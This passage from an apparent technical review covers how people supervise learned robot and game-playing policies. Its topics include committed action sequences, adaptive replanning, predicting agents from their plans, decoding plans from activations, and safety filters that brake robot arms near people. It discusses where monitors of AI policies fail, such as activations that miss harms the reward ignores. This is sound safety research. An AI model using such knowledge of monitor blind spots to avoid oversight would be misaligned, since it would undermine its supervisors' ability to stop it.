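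SRL's results show that a policy can observe rarely and still do fairly well in a predictable world. Nothing unexpected, such as a hand or a new obstacle, enters these simulations, so a policy that acts without observing misses mainly the effects of its own errors. Some of the gains also come from sequences too short for a person to react to. Sixteen actions last 128 milliseconds on Hopper and 240 on the humanoid, but 800 on Ant, where SRL scored 0.54 against 0.16. Ant is therefore the most encouraging of the three for human supervision, though FAS measures only reward. It would not distinguish a policy that a supervisor could safely stop at any moment from one that was often in mid-jump and unsafe to stop.

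### Whether small errors shrink

The theorems that favour commitment rely on small errors fading while a sequence runs. In October 2026, Goyal measured whether such errors fade in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, from lifting an object to opening kitchen drawers.

Goyal altered the first action at each of many states by about a trained policy's typical error. The simulator then replayed the rest of the sequence unchanged, and Goyal tracked the distance between the altered run and the original. Goyal fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that distance, took the slope as the error's growth rate, and averaged it over eight altered runs per state. For ten tasks with trained policies, Goyal repeated the test with the policy replanning after every step. Both runs in each pair used the same random draws, so they differed only because of the injected error.

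Goyal called a state stable if the error shrank at a rate that would at least halve it over 24 steps, and unstable if it grew at a rate that would at least double it. If the change was smaller, or its direction was statistically unclear, the state counted as unresolved. Without replanning, 0 to 5.5% of states were stable and 3 to 31% were unstable, depending on the task and on whether the states came from demonstrations or from the policy's own runs. At least two-thirds were unresolved in every case.

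Halving an error in 24 steps is a modest requirement. If deviations shrank by a tenth at every step, as in an earlier example, only 8% of the error would remain after 24 steps. Few of the states Goyal measured come close to that reduction.

Replanning did not help much. When the policy observed at every step, each task had only 3 to 88 stable states and hundreds that were not stable. Replanning often stopped an error from clearly growing, but it hardly ever made a growing error clearly shrink.

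The share of unstable states also depends heavily on how many steps are measured. In demonstrations of the lifting task, 21.1% of states were unstable over 24 steps but 69.7% over 8, because errors tend to grow quickly in the first few steps and then level off. Goyal points out that a short sequence may end while the error is still growing, whereas a longer one spreads the same early growth over more actions. This is not yet an argument for long sequences, because each run contained only one injected error, so the experiment cannot show whether errors from successive queries add up.

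The results mean that designers cannot count on the machine's own dynamics to reduce errors during long commitments. Committed policies may still perform well, since in most states the error neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank, but the guarantee that assumes errors fade does not apply to most of these states. Designers also cannot rely on a policy that takes a new observation at every step to correct its own mistakes. Goyal attributes this to training on expert recordings, which contain little recovery from mistakes, and recommends training on disturbed states as well.

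A supervisor should therefore not assume that a shorter execution horizon makes a robot safer, or that an override that only makes the policy choose again will undo an error. However, these were small errors in the robot's own movement. A policy that cannot shrink a small error in position might still steer around a hand that appears in its camera image, but Goyal did not test this.

Goyal also trained a network to tell unstable states from stable ones using camera images and the robot's own joint readings. Given one state of each kind, the network ranked them correctly 63 to 94% of the time on the tasks with enough stable examples. On demonstrations of a task called square, accuracy rose from 71 to 83% when the network also received the planned actions, so software can extract some information about risk from a planned sequence. However, the ranking test left out the unresolved states, which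 are the large majority over 24 steps, so a warning light based on this network would be less reliable in use.

### Changing the length of commitment during a run

Any fixed execution horizon is a compromise if errors behave differently across states. Several recent methods choose the horizon B during the run, and they differ mainly in what triggers a new observation.

Some methods choose when to replan using signals from the policy or its planned motion. *PACE* (2026) has the robot replan where the planned movement slows markedly. Wang and colleagues use the policy's attention weights, which show how strongly the network links one part of a sequence to another, to estimate how far ahead the policy can usefully predict. This estimated horizon shortens when the robot grasps or places something. Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC) samples several action sequences and cuts execution short where the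 sampled actions differ widely. Other methods learn when to replan through experience. *Continue or Replan?* (2026) adds a small module that estimates the probability of continuing and is rewarded in training for replanning efficiently.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking*, compare the next action in the old sequence with the first action of a newly computed one. If the two actions point in nearly the same direction, the robot keeps the old sequence. Otherwise, it switches to the new one. The two actions tended to agree while the robot carried something and to differ when it was about to grasp. A change between successive sequences can also serve as a failure alarm.

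On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, the system scored 0.82 and the plain policy scored 0.50. When a strong disturbance kept moving the block, the scores were 0.26 and 0.20. These gains also reflect a separate technique that steers each new sequence away from what the policy would have done a moment earlier. The method saves no computation, because the policy still runs at every step. A supervisor also cannot rely on the robot to finish a sequence, because it may drop the old sequence at any step.

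Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, compare predicted outcomes instead of actions. Two different movements can both put a mug in a microwave, while two almost identical movements near the handle can end differently. Their method samples three candidate sequences and uses a world model, a learned simulator, to predict what would follow from each. For each future step it computes

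U = D / M

where D is how much the three predicted scenes differ from their average, and M is how much they differ from the present scene. M is the sum of D and the change that all three candidates share, so U is the fraction of the predicted change that depends on which candidate the robot chooses. If the shared change is 9 and the disagreement is 1, U is 0.1. If the disagreement grows to 9, U is 0.5. The robot commits up to the step where U starts to rise faster, or to the longest permitted sequence if the data show no such bend.

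In one test on 24 simulated tasks, the method raised the success rate of a leading VLA from 88.1% to 93.5%. The unmodified policy always executed five actions, and fixing B at eight or ten instead achieved most of the same gain, bringing success to 92.9%. The adaptive horizon without the further step of picking the most typical candidate reached 91.3%. On a real robot, success rose from 67% to 72% over 100 runs with each version, a difference that chance could easily produce. The method also depends on the world model. If the model responds too little to the robot's actions, the predicted futures will agree even when the real ones would not.

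*Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) gives stronger evidence for adapting B. Its method also uses predictions to decide how much of a sequence to execute. On three real-robot tasks, the method succeeded in 74.4% of runs, compared with 41.1% for the best fixed horizon, ten actions. It replanned about 13 times per run. A robot that always executed thirty actions replanned about 12 times per run and succeeded in 40% of runs. Since the two replanned about equally often, the improvement seems to come from replanning at better moments.

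A poorly chosen trigger can make a policy perform worse. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li and colleagues tested AAC on a real arm that picked a cube from a conveyor belt, with 45 trials per setting. AAC never beat the best fixed horizon. Sampling several sequences delayed the next one, and the spread of the samples was a poor guide to when a new image would help. The spread is large when several actions are equally good, even though a new image would change nothing, and small when the policy is confident, even if the cube is about to move out of reach.

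The same experiments show that replanning can stall a robot. One version of the policy barely moved the robot during the first steps of each sequence. If the robot replanned early, it saw almost the same scene, started slowly again and never got past the slow start. This version worked best when it executed fifteen actions at a time, while a version with less training worked best with five. An operator who interrupted the version with more training and made it replan might see it stall in the same way.

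Adaptive horizons also change how much warning a supervisor gets. The methods above tend to commit for longer while the robot moves freely and for less time near contact, so the supervisor gets the least warning when a gripper closes on something. In the experiments with predicted futures, B ranged from 4 to 10 actions. At twenty actions a second, the supervisor would have 0.15 to 0.45 seconds of warning before the last committed action.

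A supervisor can get earlier warning from the actions a policy predicts beyond those it commits to, but these predictions are less accurate. *When to Switch* (2026) reports that errors grow towards the end of a sequence. In its simulations, policies did better when they predicted forty actions and executed the first twenty than when they predicted only twenty and executed them all, probably because the robot never carried out the least accurate half.

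Most of these experiments measure success and count queries. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that success rates alone don't capture the trade-off. It recommends that researchers also report reaction delay, wasted actions and how often someone has to intervene. Those figures would help show whether an adaptive horizon makes a robot easier to supervise as well as more successful.

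### Fewer, larger instructions in air traffic control

Software can also make a sequence easier to read by merging its small steps. A human air traffic controller says "turn right 70 degrees" instead of saying "turn right 10 degrees" seven times. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) do the same for a learned policy that directs two simulated aircraft. Every six seconds the policy can turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing, so it has five possible actions.

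The training reward includes a penalty that is largest just after an instruction and fades over the following minute, which favours short bursts of instructions. If the penalty starts at 1 and falls by a tenth at each step, seven turns in a row incur a total penalty of 11.5, while seven turns spaced a minute apart incur 38.5. Once the policy has learned to act in bursts, a separate program merges each burst into one instruction. It holds the simulated aircraft still, queries the policy, adds the 10-degree turn to the commanded heading and queries again. When the policy's output is to do nothing or to instruct the other aircraft, the program issues the total turn as a single instruction.

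Without the penalty, the policy gave an average of 113 instructions per half-hour run. The penalty reduced this to 14.5, and merging reduced it further to 7.2, or about one every four minutes. A policy trained with 37 possible actions, including turns of up to 90 degrees, gave 6.3, but the difference from 7.2 was not statistically significant. Merging therefore gave similarly few instructions with far fewer actions to learn. The study ran entirely in simulation and reports no test with air traffic controllers, so it does not show whether they would spot a bad instruction sooner in this form.

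The merged instructions also commit the policy less blindly than a robot's action sequence does. After ordering a 70-degree turn, the policy still receives a new observation six seconds later and can give a different instruction.

When the aircraft also had to avoid each other, the workload rose sharply. The policy with merged instructions issued 81.2 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds, and the 37-action policy issued 126.3. Aircraft came closer together than the required five nautical miles in one of 100 runs with merging and nine of 100 with the 37-action policy. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller set of actions, which makes the task easier to learn in the same training time, so the result is not evidence that merging itself prevents conflicts.

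The avoidance reward would help with overrides because it penalises the policy whenever the aircraft would pass too close together if nobody gave further instructions. A policy that learns to reliably avoid this penalty leaves the aircraft on courses that stay safe for a while after a controller switches the policy off.

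## Simulation experiments on predicting an agent from its plan

A policy can perform well and still be hard to predict, even for someone who can see its plan. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much seeing an agent's plan helps to predict its actions. They trained four agents to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

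A separate neural network, the predictor, then predicted each agent's next five actions. In the baseline test, it received only the puzzle's current state and the action the agent had just chosen. In the main test, it also received part of the computation behind that action. For two of the agents, this was activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

| Agent | How it chooses an action | What the predictor also received |
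|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches possible futures in a learned world model, using a search procedure its designers wrote | The future that the search visited most often |
| Thinker | Has learned for itself how to plan with a world model | All the futures it simulated |
| DRC | Has no world model or search procedure, but behaves as if it plans | Activations from its network's memory |
| IMPALA | Has no world model or search procedure and shows no sign of planning | Activations from a late layer of its network |

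Each agent trained for 25 million steps. The predictor learned from up to 50,000 further steps of play, and Chung and colleagues tested it on another 10,000. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

MuZero's plan raised the predictor's accuracy from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy on each action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount, while the activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. The improvement for IMPALA, which does not seem to plan, suggests that activations can help without containing a plan. They may be easier for a predictor to learn from than the raw picture of the puzzle.

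Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and had the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Plans again improved the forecasts for MuZero and Thinker, but activations did not help for DRC or IMPALA, probably because these agents had no reason to track a square that never affected their reward. The world models had learned to reproduce everything in the picture, so the blue square could appear in the plans. Similarly, if a robot's reward leaves out harm to someone's fingers, its activations might contain little about the fingers, and a monitor that relied on those activations could miss the danger.

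The predictor was a network that could learn from thousands of examples when MuZero tends to depart from its plan, and about one in eight of its forecasts still contained an error. A human supervisor who assumed that MuZero would follow its plan might do worse. Chung and colleagues warn that a false forecast of unsafe behaviour could lead someone to shut down an agent that would have acted safely.

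MuZero and Thinker also replan before every action, so they may not follow the plans they show. If the agent were committed to a list of five actions, anyone who knew the rules could work out whether it would reach the blue square, because every move in ordinary Sokoban has a fixed result. The 87% is therefore evidence of how informative a plan can be without commitment, in a puzzle where nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

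### Previewing a reactive policy

People can also preview the actions of a policy that makes no plan. The policy chooses an action, a world model predicts the next state, and the two repeat this in turn, as in the online planning that Patel and Siegelmann tested. Five rounds give a five-action preview, while the real machine keeps reacting to every new observation. If such previews are good enough, designers do not need to make a policy commit to sequences just so that people can see what it will do next.

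Chung and colleagues simulated DRC and IMPALA in this way and gave the simulated runs to the predictor. The predictor forecast these two agents better than it forecast MuZero and Thinker from their plans. The world models were so close to the real puzzle that the simulated agents behaved almost exactly like the real ones. However, some of the gap may exist because the agents differ in how predictable they are. One simulated run was enough because the agents always took the action they rated highest. An agent that acts partly at random would need several runs, and its supervisor would have to consider several possible futures.

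To see what happens when the world model is poor, Chung and colleagues repeated the tests under three kinds of damage:

- They shrank the world model's network. In one example, the smaller model predicted that the agent would push a box through a wall.
- They made a quarter of the agent's actions fail at random. At least one action would then fail in about three-quarters of all five-step stretches, which a model that predicts a single outcome cannot foresee.
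- They displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position.

Action forecasts based on the planners' plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulated runs. Neither method was consistently more robust for forecasts about the blue square. These tests used one agent of each type instead of three, and every agent played badly when its position was uncertain, so the evidence is weaker than for the undamaged models.

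Chung and colleagues suggest that planning can tolerate a poor model because it depends more on good reward estimates than on exact predictions of each future state. In a simulated run, however, each wrong prediction is fed back into the policy. The policy may then choose an action that it would never choose in reality, which makes the next prediction worse. A committed sequence avoids this problem because errors in the world model cannot change actions that are already fixed.

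Simulation also takes time. Suppose a reactive policy acts twenty times a second and needs 25 milliseconds to choose each action. Previewing twenty actions takes twenty sequential choices, or half a second on a second processor, even if the world model adds no delay. The supervisor would see the last action about 0.45 seconds before it was due. Under the same assumptions, a policy that outputs all twenty actions at once would give the supervisor 0.95 seconds. A small, fast policy would lose much less time, but large robot policies are often slow.

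The world model must also predict whatever the policy takes as input, which is a small grid in Sokoban but a set of camera images for many robot arms. In 2024 Chung and colleagues thought this might rule out simulation for tasks such as driving with cameras. Robots have since begun to use such predictions. *Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review, describes systems that compare the predicted results of candidate actions, and one that looks for likely failures in imagined runs and revises its plan. But *World Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that a world model is not a perfect simulator, and that its practical value depends partly on whether imagined runs stay stable. A designer who wanted to preview a reactive arm would have to test whether they stay stable over the length of the preview and in the situations where the arm could hurt someone.

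### Plans inside a network's activations

If an agent without an explicit planner forms a plan internally, software might be able to read that plan without running a simulation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent that played Sokoban. Each layer of the agent's network keeps 32 numbers, called activations, for every square of the board. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of activations, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either prediction could also be "never".

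Using activations from the network's second layer, the probe for boxes identified 91 to 93% of the squares where a box would later be pushed in a given direction, and about the same share of its predicted pushes were correct. The probe for the agent's own steps scored 81 to 84% on both measures with the same layer. Probes that received only the visible contents of a square did far worse. When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of a level, its network kept computing and the arrows became more accurate.

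Bush and colleagues then edited the plans to find out whether the agent used them. In 200 specially designed levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. They changed the activations to represent squares on the short path more like squares the agent would never step onto, and the start of the long path more like its next step. The agent took the long path in 90 to 99% of trials, depending on the layer they edited. In another 200 levels, similar edits made it push a box along the longer route in 56 to 81% of trials. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34% of trials for the agent's path and 4 to 32% for the box's route. Some edits also led the agent to solve levels that it otherwise solved only with extra time to compute.

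In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same design on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but editing the agent's plan was less reliable. On average, an edit to a box's planned direction changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any one, because the agent often did not carry out edits that would get a box stuck. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

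In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later showed that the plan can be read without training a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network's memory, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, high values marked parts of a future route, such as squares from which a box would move right. Erasing these 59 channels at each step cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, whereas erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 channels. Their main results also held in four more networks that they trained separately.

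Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also decoded plans from the activations of a language model that moved through a grid one step at a time and reasoned in words before each move (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). The activations contained more information about the longer plan before this reasoning than after it, when they mostly reflected the next action. A monitor that read them just before the model acted would therefore recover less of the plan than one that read them earlier.

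The main thing these decoded plans don't give a supervisor is timing. Bush and colleagues tested whether the DRC agent stored an ordered list of actions by training probes to predict its action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. The probes did only a little better than probes that received the visible board. The agent's plan is more like a map marked with arrows than a schedule, and when the map contains several routes, it is usually unclear which one the agent will follow next. This may be one reason why DRC's activations helped so little with exact five-action forecasts, although the agent in that study had only a tenth as much training as the one Bush and colleagues examined.

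The channels roughly indicate the order of moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the later move first appears in a long-term channel, then shifts to a short-term channel once the earlier push is over. A display could use this to separate moves due soon from later ones, but not to give an exact time, such as 1.2 seconds until a box reaches a corridor.

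A decoded plan can also change while someone is reading it. The agent sometimes walks in circles before a push it cannot undo, which gives its network more time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changes 60% faster while it circles. Reading plans this way depends on the network's memory being laid out like the board, and Bush and colleagues do not expect that of every agent. A robot arm's policy may have no comparable layout, and its developers would have to retrain any probes when they updated the policy.

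Editing a network's plan is a poor substitute for a stop button that cuts power to the motors. An edit that works half the time can show that the network relies on its plan, but it is not reliable enough to keep a gripper away from a person's hand. Its effect also ends when the editing stops, whereas the stop button does not depend on how the network responds.

### Explaining whole sequences

Explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to make learned policies understandable, has rarely addressed sequences of actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. In it, 176 works explain a policy as a whole, 90 explain single actions, and only 13 explain sequences.

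Six of the 13 works use counterfactual sequences, which show how a run would have gone if the agent had acted differently. In Alabdulkarim and Riedl's method, the user proposes another action, software works out what the agent would have done next, and the explanation compares the two runs by the kinds of reward they bring. Fox and colleagues wanted a similar comparison for automated planners. Another four works pick out the moments that mattered most. EDGE, for example, marks the steps in a game of Pong that contributed most to a defeat. The other three describe the agent's actions in terms people can understand.

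EDGE was built to explain games that are already over, though marking the important moments could also help a supervisor who has half a second to read sixteen actions. Some work on explaining single actions comes closer to a preview. Saulières lists five works that explain an action by the sequences it could lead to, including one that reduces the possible futures to the best, worst and most likely cases.

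Few researchers have checked whether such explanations help anyone. Saulières found that 55 of 238 papers in the field included a user study. One test of counterfactual sequences gives reason for caution. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) presents a method that takes the last few actions before a failure and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided it. The search favours small, recent changes that would also work if other things had gone slightly differently. In a highway simulation, it found an alternative for 89% of 247 crashes, while simpler methods found one for 15 to 53%.

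Gajcin and Dusparic then showed 60 people ten crashes with explanations. Half saw which action to change and what the car should have done instead, and the other half saw only which action to change. Everyone then judged nine new crashes without any explanation. The group that had seen full alternatives picked out the faulty action 42.6% of the time and found a way to prevent the crash 17.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% and 18.5% for the other group.

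The fuller explanations made no measurable difference to performance, but the people who saw full alternatives rated the explanations as significantly more useful and detailed, and felt significantly more confident that they understood the car's behaviour. A supervisor with that confidence might let a bad sequence run, or interrupt a good one, without noticing that their judgement had not improved. Everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the study cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

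## Robot experiments on checking a sequence and braking along it

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a path-consistent safety filter for policies that output action sequences, and tests it on a robot arm working close to people. The filter sits between the policy and the motors and checks the planned motion every millisecond, whereas even the fastest person needs 150 milliseconds to react. It can slow or stop the arm, but it never steers the arm off the path the policy planned. It guards only against dangerous contact with people and moving objects, and leaves predicting task failure to other monitors.

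### One cycle of the filter

The policy takes in camera images and the arm's joint angles, and outputs a sequence of small changes to those angles. The filter then works as follows:

1. It adds up the changes, starting from the arm's current position, to get a list of waypoints for the actions that the arm will execute before the next query.
2. It computes the fastest smooth trajectory through all the waypoints that respects limits on the joints' speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).
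3. It takes the next short piece of that trajectory and appends a stopping motion, which brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
4. It computes every place the arm could occupy during this combined motion, and every place a nearby person could reach in the same time.
5. If the combined motion passes the safety test, the arm executes the short piece. If not, the arm follows the last stopping motion that passed.

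Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the policy supplies a new sequence. In the experiments, one check took 0.20 milliseconds on average, and computing a new trajectory took about 5 milliseconds. If the arm has stopped for a hand, the next check can pass once the hand withdraws, and the arm speeds up again along the same path. An overcautious check therefore usually causes only a delay.

The safety test depends on whether the job involves contact with people. If the arm must never touch anyone while moving, the space it could occupy before it stops must not overlap with the space a person could reach. If contact is part of the job, as when a person hands the robot a block, the spaces may overlap as long as the arm's kinetic energy stays below a limit. Römer and colleagues used limits of 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away, 0.014 for a hand the arm could trap, and 0.001 for an eye. For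 a part of the arm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms, these correspond to speeds of about 51, 12 and 3 centimetres per second.

### Why a safe stop is always available

The proof comes from an earlier paper, *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022). The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. It makes its first small move only if the program has already found a safe stop from the end of that move. During the move, the program looks for a safe stop from the end of the next one. The arm continues if the program finds one and otherwise takes the stop found before. The arm therefore always has a checked stop, and every stop ends in a safe state, so the program never has to predict the distant future.

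The arm may not make a move until the program has checked the stop that would follow it, so the filter, unlike a human supervisor, acts before any hazard appears.

The check also has to allow for how people might move while the arm brakes. Römer and colleagues limit acceleration in planned motion to 10 radians per second squared. At that limit, a joint turning at 2 radians per second takes about 0.2 seconds to stop. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in that time. If the measurement of the hand's position is 50 milliseconds old, the filter has to allow another 8 centimetres. A slower arm stops sooner, so the filter can let it move closer to a hand.

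The proof holds only under several assumptions:

- The sensors measure people's positions with a known maximum error and delay. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, used a motion-tracking system to achieve this.
- Nobody moves faster than a set limit. The 2022 version used 2 metres per second and the 2024 version gives 1.6 as an example, both taken from safety standards. Someone who stumbles towards the arm might move faster.
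- The arm follows the computed trajectory to within a known error. The 2022 version assumed that it followed the trajectory exactly.
- A stopped arm is safe.

The computer must also finish its checks on time. *Physical AI* warns that a fault in a shared power supply, memory or position estimate can disable a policy and its safeguards together. The survey also notes that a robot can obey every force and speed limit while carrying a cup to the wrong place. The filter inspects a sequence for dangerous contact, so it can pass a sequence that contains this kind of mistake.

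The energy limit also does not help when a gripper stops while closed on someone's fingers. Thumm and colleagues limit the energy of the initial impact but leave the continued squeezing to other safeguards.

### Whole sequences against single actions

Römer and colleagues tested the filter on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. A ball moved around the tabletop as an obstacle. They compared the filter with a version that handled the actions in each sequence one at a time, and with a control barrier function, which changes the arm's path as an obstacle gets close. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, out of 100 per task.

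| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Filter's trajectories, braking switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Whole sequences, limited force | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Whole sequences, no contact | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| One action at a time, limited force | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One action at a time, no contact | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
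| Control barrier function, no contact | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With limited force, giving the filter whole sequences raised average success from 0.44 to 0.72. The barrier function scored 0.04, but it had to meet the stricter no-contact rule, so the fair comparison is with 0.69.

The single-action version does poorly because it plans every movement to end at a standstill. The arm can stop at each waypoint, which is very slow, or it can set off for the next waypoint before reaching the current one, so that its path cuts corners. Cutting corners hardly matters when lifting a cube but ruins the fitting of a nut. A filter given the whole sequence can plan a path through all the waypoints without stopping. Both versions have the same safety guarantee, so the longer sequence improved only the robot's performance.

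Braking did not measurably reduce the success rate, which was 0.70 with braking off and about the same with it on. But the standard controller's success rate was 0.91. Römer and colleagues attribute most of this gap to small errors in converting gripper movements into joint angles, which lowered success most on the nut task. Adding this filter to a working robot could therefore reduce its performance even if the filter never had to brake.

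The robots also committed to only about 0.2 seconds of action at a time, which is too short for a person to use. The simulated robot executed two 100-millisecond actions before its next query, and the real robot executed six 33-millisecond actions.

### Results on a real arm

The real arm did three tasks: sorting red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table, taking blocks handed over by a moving hand, and putting a fork with food into a mouth. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration. Most tests used a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence by gradually removing noise from random numbers. A small vision-language-action model (VLA) also did the handover task.

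| Job and policy | Success without filter | Success with filter | Share of time breaking the safety rule, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Handover, VLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Each success rate comes from 30 runs. Every run without the filter broke the safety rule at some point, and no run with it did. Breaking the rule means, for example, that the arm was moving too fast for a place where a person could have reached it, not that it hurt anyone. The filter enforced its rule with little or no reduction in task success, but 120 filtered runs are too few to measure how often rare failures, such as a tracking error, would defeat it.

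The filter's smooth trajectories even saved time. With nobody at the table, the arm finished sorting in 21.7 seconds on average, compared with 25.2 seconds when the policy's actions went directly to the controller. It succeeded in 93% of runs with or without the filter.

### Why leaving the path hurts

A control barrier function limits how fast the gap between the robot and an obstacle may shrink. If h is the gap minus a safety margin, h may fall at a rate of at most α × h, where α is a constant the designer chooses. With α at 2 per second, the arm may approach at 40 centimetres per second when h is 20 centimetres, but only at 10 centimetres per second when h is 5 centimetres. If an action would exceed this limit, a filter enforcing it makes the smallest change that brings the action within it. This usually removes some of the movement towards the obstacle and keeps the sideways movement,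 so the arm drifts off its planned path. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that likewise changes each action in a VLA's sequence as little as possible, and makes an emergency stop if no safe action exists.

In the sorting job, the arm succeeded in 43% of runs with a barrier function and 80% with path-consistent braking. The barrier function often pushed the arm into positions that the policy's training recordings did not cover, and the policy struggled to recover from them. Braking leaves the arm on its path, so its position is still familiar to the policy. Römer and colleagues also kept explicit speed measurements out of the inputs to the real-robot policies, so that a slow or stopped arm would not produce unfamiliar inputs. A policy that received its own speed might perform less well with braking.

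How much a detour lowers a policy's success rate depends on its training data. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested two VLAs on an arm that had to put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path, with 20 runs for each combination of policy, task and training data. Without a filter, policies trained only on direct movements hit the obstacle in every run. A barrier-function filter prevented all the collisions, but those policies finished the task in only 5 to 40% of runs.

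Other policies were trained on the same number of recordings, but most showed people taking curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way. With the barrier function, these policies finished safely in 65 to 75% of runs. Recordings of people steering around obstacles raised this to 75 to 90%. The varied recordings did not remove the need for the barrier function. Without it, one policy trained on curved and offset paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones.

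With path-consistent braking, the arm would probably have completed few of these runs, because the obstacle never moved out of the way. The arm would have stopped safely in front of it and waited. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles and left fixed ones to future work. A robot in a cluttered kitchen would need to wait for a passing hand and also go around a bottle left on the counter.

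### Where stopping is not safe

The proof requires a state in which the machine can safely remain, and stopping on the planned path does not always provide one. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride can fall. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its automatic recovery has to fly a manoeuvre instead. An arm carrying a pan of hot water can stop on its path while the water keeps moving. In the feeding task, a fork that stops inside a person's mouth has no kinetic energy, but the person can still move against it.

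The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between stopping a machine by cutting power at once, by braking and then cutting power, and by braking with the power left on. Cutting power can release a load that the motors were holding up, so the right choice depends on what the machine is carrying.

The same proof works with a different safe state. *Physical AI* describes predictive safety filters, which accept a command only if a backup trajectory can then take the machine to states where a known controller can keep it safe. For a drone with enough battery, the safe state could be a hover. The designer then has to show that the drone can always reach a safe hover, which is harder than showing that an arm can brake.

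### Correcting the whole sequence

A filter can also change a sequence as a whole. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, argue that applying a barrier function to each action separately makes it overreact to small disturbances, so the arm jitters. Their alternative searches for a complete new sequence that stays close to the policy's original, changes little from one action to the next and keeps its distance from obstacles. If h is again the gap minus the margin, the distance rule is

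h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

where γ sets how quickly the arm may approach. With γ at 0.2 and h at 10 centimetres, h must be at least 8 centimetres after one step and 6.4 after two.

However, the rule is soft, meaning the program may break it at any step by accepting a penalty. The method therefore makes collisions less likely but does not rule them out. The method also corrects each sequence before the arm starts to execute it, so the correction does not account for a hand that appears unexpectedly partway through, whereas path-consistent braking checks again within a millisecond or so.

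Cui and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that had to move a bowl onto a plate while a fragile bottle stood in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the correction and went around the bottle with it. They give no success rates for the real robot, so the test shows that the method can work, but not how often it does or whether it works better than correcting one action at a time.

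The choice of filter also affects what a supervisor can learn from a preview. If the filter can reroute the arm, a preview of the policy's original sequence may show a path the arm won't take, so the preview has to show the corrected sequence. With path-consistent braking, the previewed path stays correct, but the timing may be wrong.

### Looking ahead without a commitment

A reactive policy can also allow an early check if a program can calculate what it will do. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, studied policies that assign a velocity to every position, like arrows on a map, and always lead to a goal. The program follows the arrows from the robot's current position and records the smallest clearance from the obstacle along the way:

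V = the minimum of h over the rest of the path

If V is negative, the robot will hit the obstacle or enter its safety margin unless something changes, even if it is far away now. If V stays at or above zero, the robot can pass close by without correction. The calculation can stop once the robot is near enough to its goal, where there is no obstacle. If the distance to the goal shrinks by a factor of e every second, a robot that starts 50 centimetres away gets within 1 centimetre in ln 50, or about 3.9, seconds, so the calculation has to cover about the next 3.9 seconds.

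On a real arm, Vats and colleagues compared this filter with a barrier function based only on the current distance. Both methods used the same learned policy for each task, and the obstacle did not move.

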